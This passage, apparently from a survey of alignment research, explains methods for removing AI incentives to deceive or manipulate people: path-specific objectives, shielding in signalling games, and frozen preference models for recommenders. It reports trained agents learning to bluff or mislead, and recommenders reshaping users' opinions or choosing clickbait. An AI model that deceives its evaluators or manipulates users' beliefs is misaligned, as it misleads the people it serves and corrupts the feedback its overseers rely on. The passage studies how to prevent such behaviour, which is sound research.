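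The problem is harder when nobody can observe the delicate state, as is normally the case with beliefs. The paper's proofs also cover unobserved states, but the system can't calculate the objective for them by itself, and the designer can do so only if she knows the unobserved state. Farquhar and colleagues list the method's limitations as the difficulty of observing beliefs and of drawing the right diagram, and the moral question of what to treat as delicate.

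A designer who uses a path-specific objective does not have to rank beliefs, but she still has to model them. She has to estimate what people would have believed under the default and how those beliefs would have affected the reward. A model of an evaluator's beliefs is supposed to provide this kind of information, so a designer who doubts such a model has similar reasons to doubt her estimate of the default.

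### When the useful effects pass through beliefs

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* applies the method to two games. In the war game described earlier, the researchers removed the link from the signaller's action to its opponent's decision during training. Bluffing then had no benefit, so the signaller learned the honest policy.

In the other game, the signaller can earn rewards only through the link. A second agent, the target, has to guess a number that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. The signaller sees the number, sends the target a message, and earns a reward if the target guesses correctly. In one round out of ten, the signaller can earn more if the target guesses the next number up, counting 0 as the number after 2. The target can't tell which rounds these are.

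An honest signaller always reports the real number, while a deceptive one reports the next number in the tempting rounds. The target does best to follow either signaller's messages, since even the deceptive one is right nine times out of ten. Once the researchers removed the link, every message was equally good for the signaller, so it learned nothing. If the signaller sends messages at random, the target will guess correctly only a third of the time. This stops the deception but leaves the target worse off than it was with the deceptive signaller.

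Human feedback has a similar structure. If an assistant's work affects its rating only through what the evaluator believes, setting that belief to a default makes the rating the same whatever the assistant does. The assistant then has no incentive to deceive the evaluator, but training can't teach it to do better work either. The method works only if part of the reward depends on the assistant's work by a route other than the evaluator's belief, such as an automatic test of whether a program runs.

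A designer can let the AI keep some useful influence by treating only certain beliefs as delicate. For example, an AI maths tutor could earn a reward for improving a student's understanding of fractions but not for anything it achieves through her political views. Separating the two would be harder for a history tutor, because learning about a war can reasonably change someone's politics.

The researchers propose an alternative called shielding, which blocks deceptive policies but allows other kinds of influence. It works as follows:

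1. Start with a reference policy that is known to be honest.
2. Search for a policy that earns more.
3. Check whether the new policy deceives the target, compared with the reference policy.
4. If it doesn't, make it the new reference policy. If it does, reject it.

The check goes through every situation that could arise in the game and rejects a policy if the signaller deceives the target, as defined behaviourally earlier, in any of them. In both games, shielding found the best honest policy.

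| | War game | Number game |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Path-specific objective | Best honest policy | Learns nothing useful |
| Shielding | Best honest policy | Best honest policy |

This is the better result, but it depends on a check that refers to the beliefs of both agents. The researchers can calculate these beliefs exactly in such simple games, but not for a real user. A check that relied on answers or a probe instead could make mistakes, and repeatedly searching for a policy that earns more and passes the check would then favour deceptive policies that it misses.

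The researchers also have to specify, for the check, which proposition the signaller might deceive the target about. That is easy when the only question is which number came up, but an assistant could mislead its user about almost anything. They describe the work as a proof of concept. The games last one step, the target never adapts, and checking every situation would soon become impractical in a larger task. The method also needs an honest policy to start from, and nobody has shown that it will reliably find a good policy.

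### Freezing a person's preferences

Everitt and colleagues suggest a simpler way to remove the recommender's incentive to change a user's opinions. The designer trains a separate model to predict the user's clicks, freezes it, and rewards the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. The recommender still has an incentive to choose posts the user would like, but changing her opinions no longer affects its reward. This is equivalent to the fixed-state version of a path-specific objective.

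The model has to predict what the user would click on with her original opinions. If its training data include the effects of earlier posts, it may learn that politics posts do well after a week of other politics posts, and the incentive will return. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict the clicks that each post would get if the user saw it by itself.

A frozen model also can't reflect good reasons for someone to change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a therapy chatbot that learns Charlie's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot keeps using those preferences, it may encourage the same patterns after he would have begun to question them. Retraining the model periodically may not help, because by then the chatbot may have persuaded him to endorse the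 patterns again.

Their framework lets a person's way of judging outcomes change over time, whether because of new beliefs, preferences or emotions. They count a system as influencing someone if this way of judging changes differently from how it would have if the system had done nothing. This is broader than a control incentive, because it includes side effects. They compare eight objectives on simple made-up cases, including these three:

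- Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if he saw them he would become a conspiracy theorist and want more.
- Derek longs to be a poet but hasn't tried. An assistant could motivate him to become one, and he would then hate it.
- A reader clicks more on clickbait at first, but then loses trust in the recommendations and clicks less.

The results for four of the objectives are below, assuming that Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories and that the system plans far enough ahead.

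| Whose judgement counts | Bob | Derek | The reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Shows him conspiracy theories | Leaves him alone | Avoids clickbait until the last step |
| The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Always chooses clickbait |
| What the person's would have been without the system | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Always chooses clickbait |
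| The person's at each moment, but the system may not influence it | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Avoids clickbait |

Using the person's judgement at each moment fails for Bob because the system loses 100 once by showing him conspiracy theories and then gains 100 at every later step. Using his judgement at the start solves this only if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, and will try to bring him back if he loses interest.

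The third row of the table is a policy baseline in which the default is to do nothing. The system makes Derek a poet because he would have gone on wanting this if it had left him alone. It neither gains nor loses anything from his later misery. A less obvious drawback is that removing the incentive to change people can also remove a good reason not to change them. In the clickbait case, an ordinary recommender that plans ahead avoids clickbait because it will lose clicks when the reader stops trusting it. If the designer treats the reader's trust as delicate, the recommender ignores this loss and always chooses clickbait.

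The fourth objective avoids all three problems by forbidding influence altogether. But in most of the paper's examples, the only policy it allows is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues also propose allowing influence if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person could come to hold. This would permit some helpful influence, but it too often rules out every action. They conclude that all eight objectives either risk harmful influence or are too cautious.

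### Choosing the default

A default of doing nothing may not be well defined, because a recommender has to put something at the top of the page. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default because a site that ranked posts by users' votes would probably show it. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary, and suggest that designers should be more careful about influence when the default is especially hard to define.

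A designer can't derive the default from the mathematics either. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. If it does, she will have more energy and be glad of the nudges. Her case has exactly the same structure and numbers as Bob's, yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Choosing "no nudges" as the default for both avoids explicitly ranking their states of mind, but it still favours the tired Diana over the energetic one.

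More recently, in *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) doubt that there is a neutral starting point. They draw on research in psychology and economics to argue that people form many of their preferences through interaction, including with the tools they use. Preferences also range from immediate wants to lasting values, and change with hunger, arousal and time. So a designer who freezes someone's preferences has to decide which ones to freeze. A food-ordering app that recorded a user's preferences just before lunch might preserve what she wanted when hungry rather than what she wanted for her health.

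Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how far a system may move someone's preferences from a baseline that suits the context, both in a single step and in total. This would allow some influence and also cover side effects, which a path-specific objective leaves out. But enforcing the limits requires measuring how far the person's preferences have moved. They also argue that measuring preferences helps to shape them, since people's answers depend on how a question is worded and on whether they have to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.
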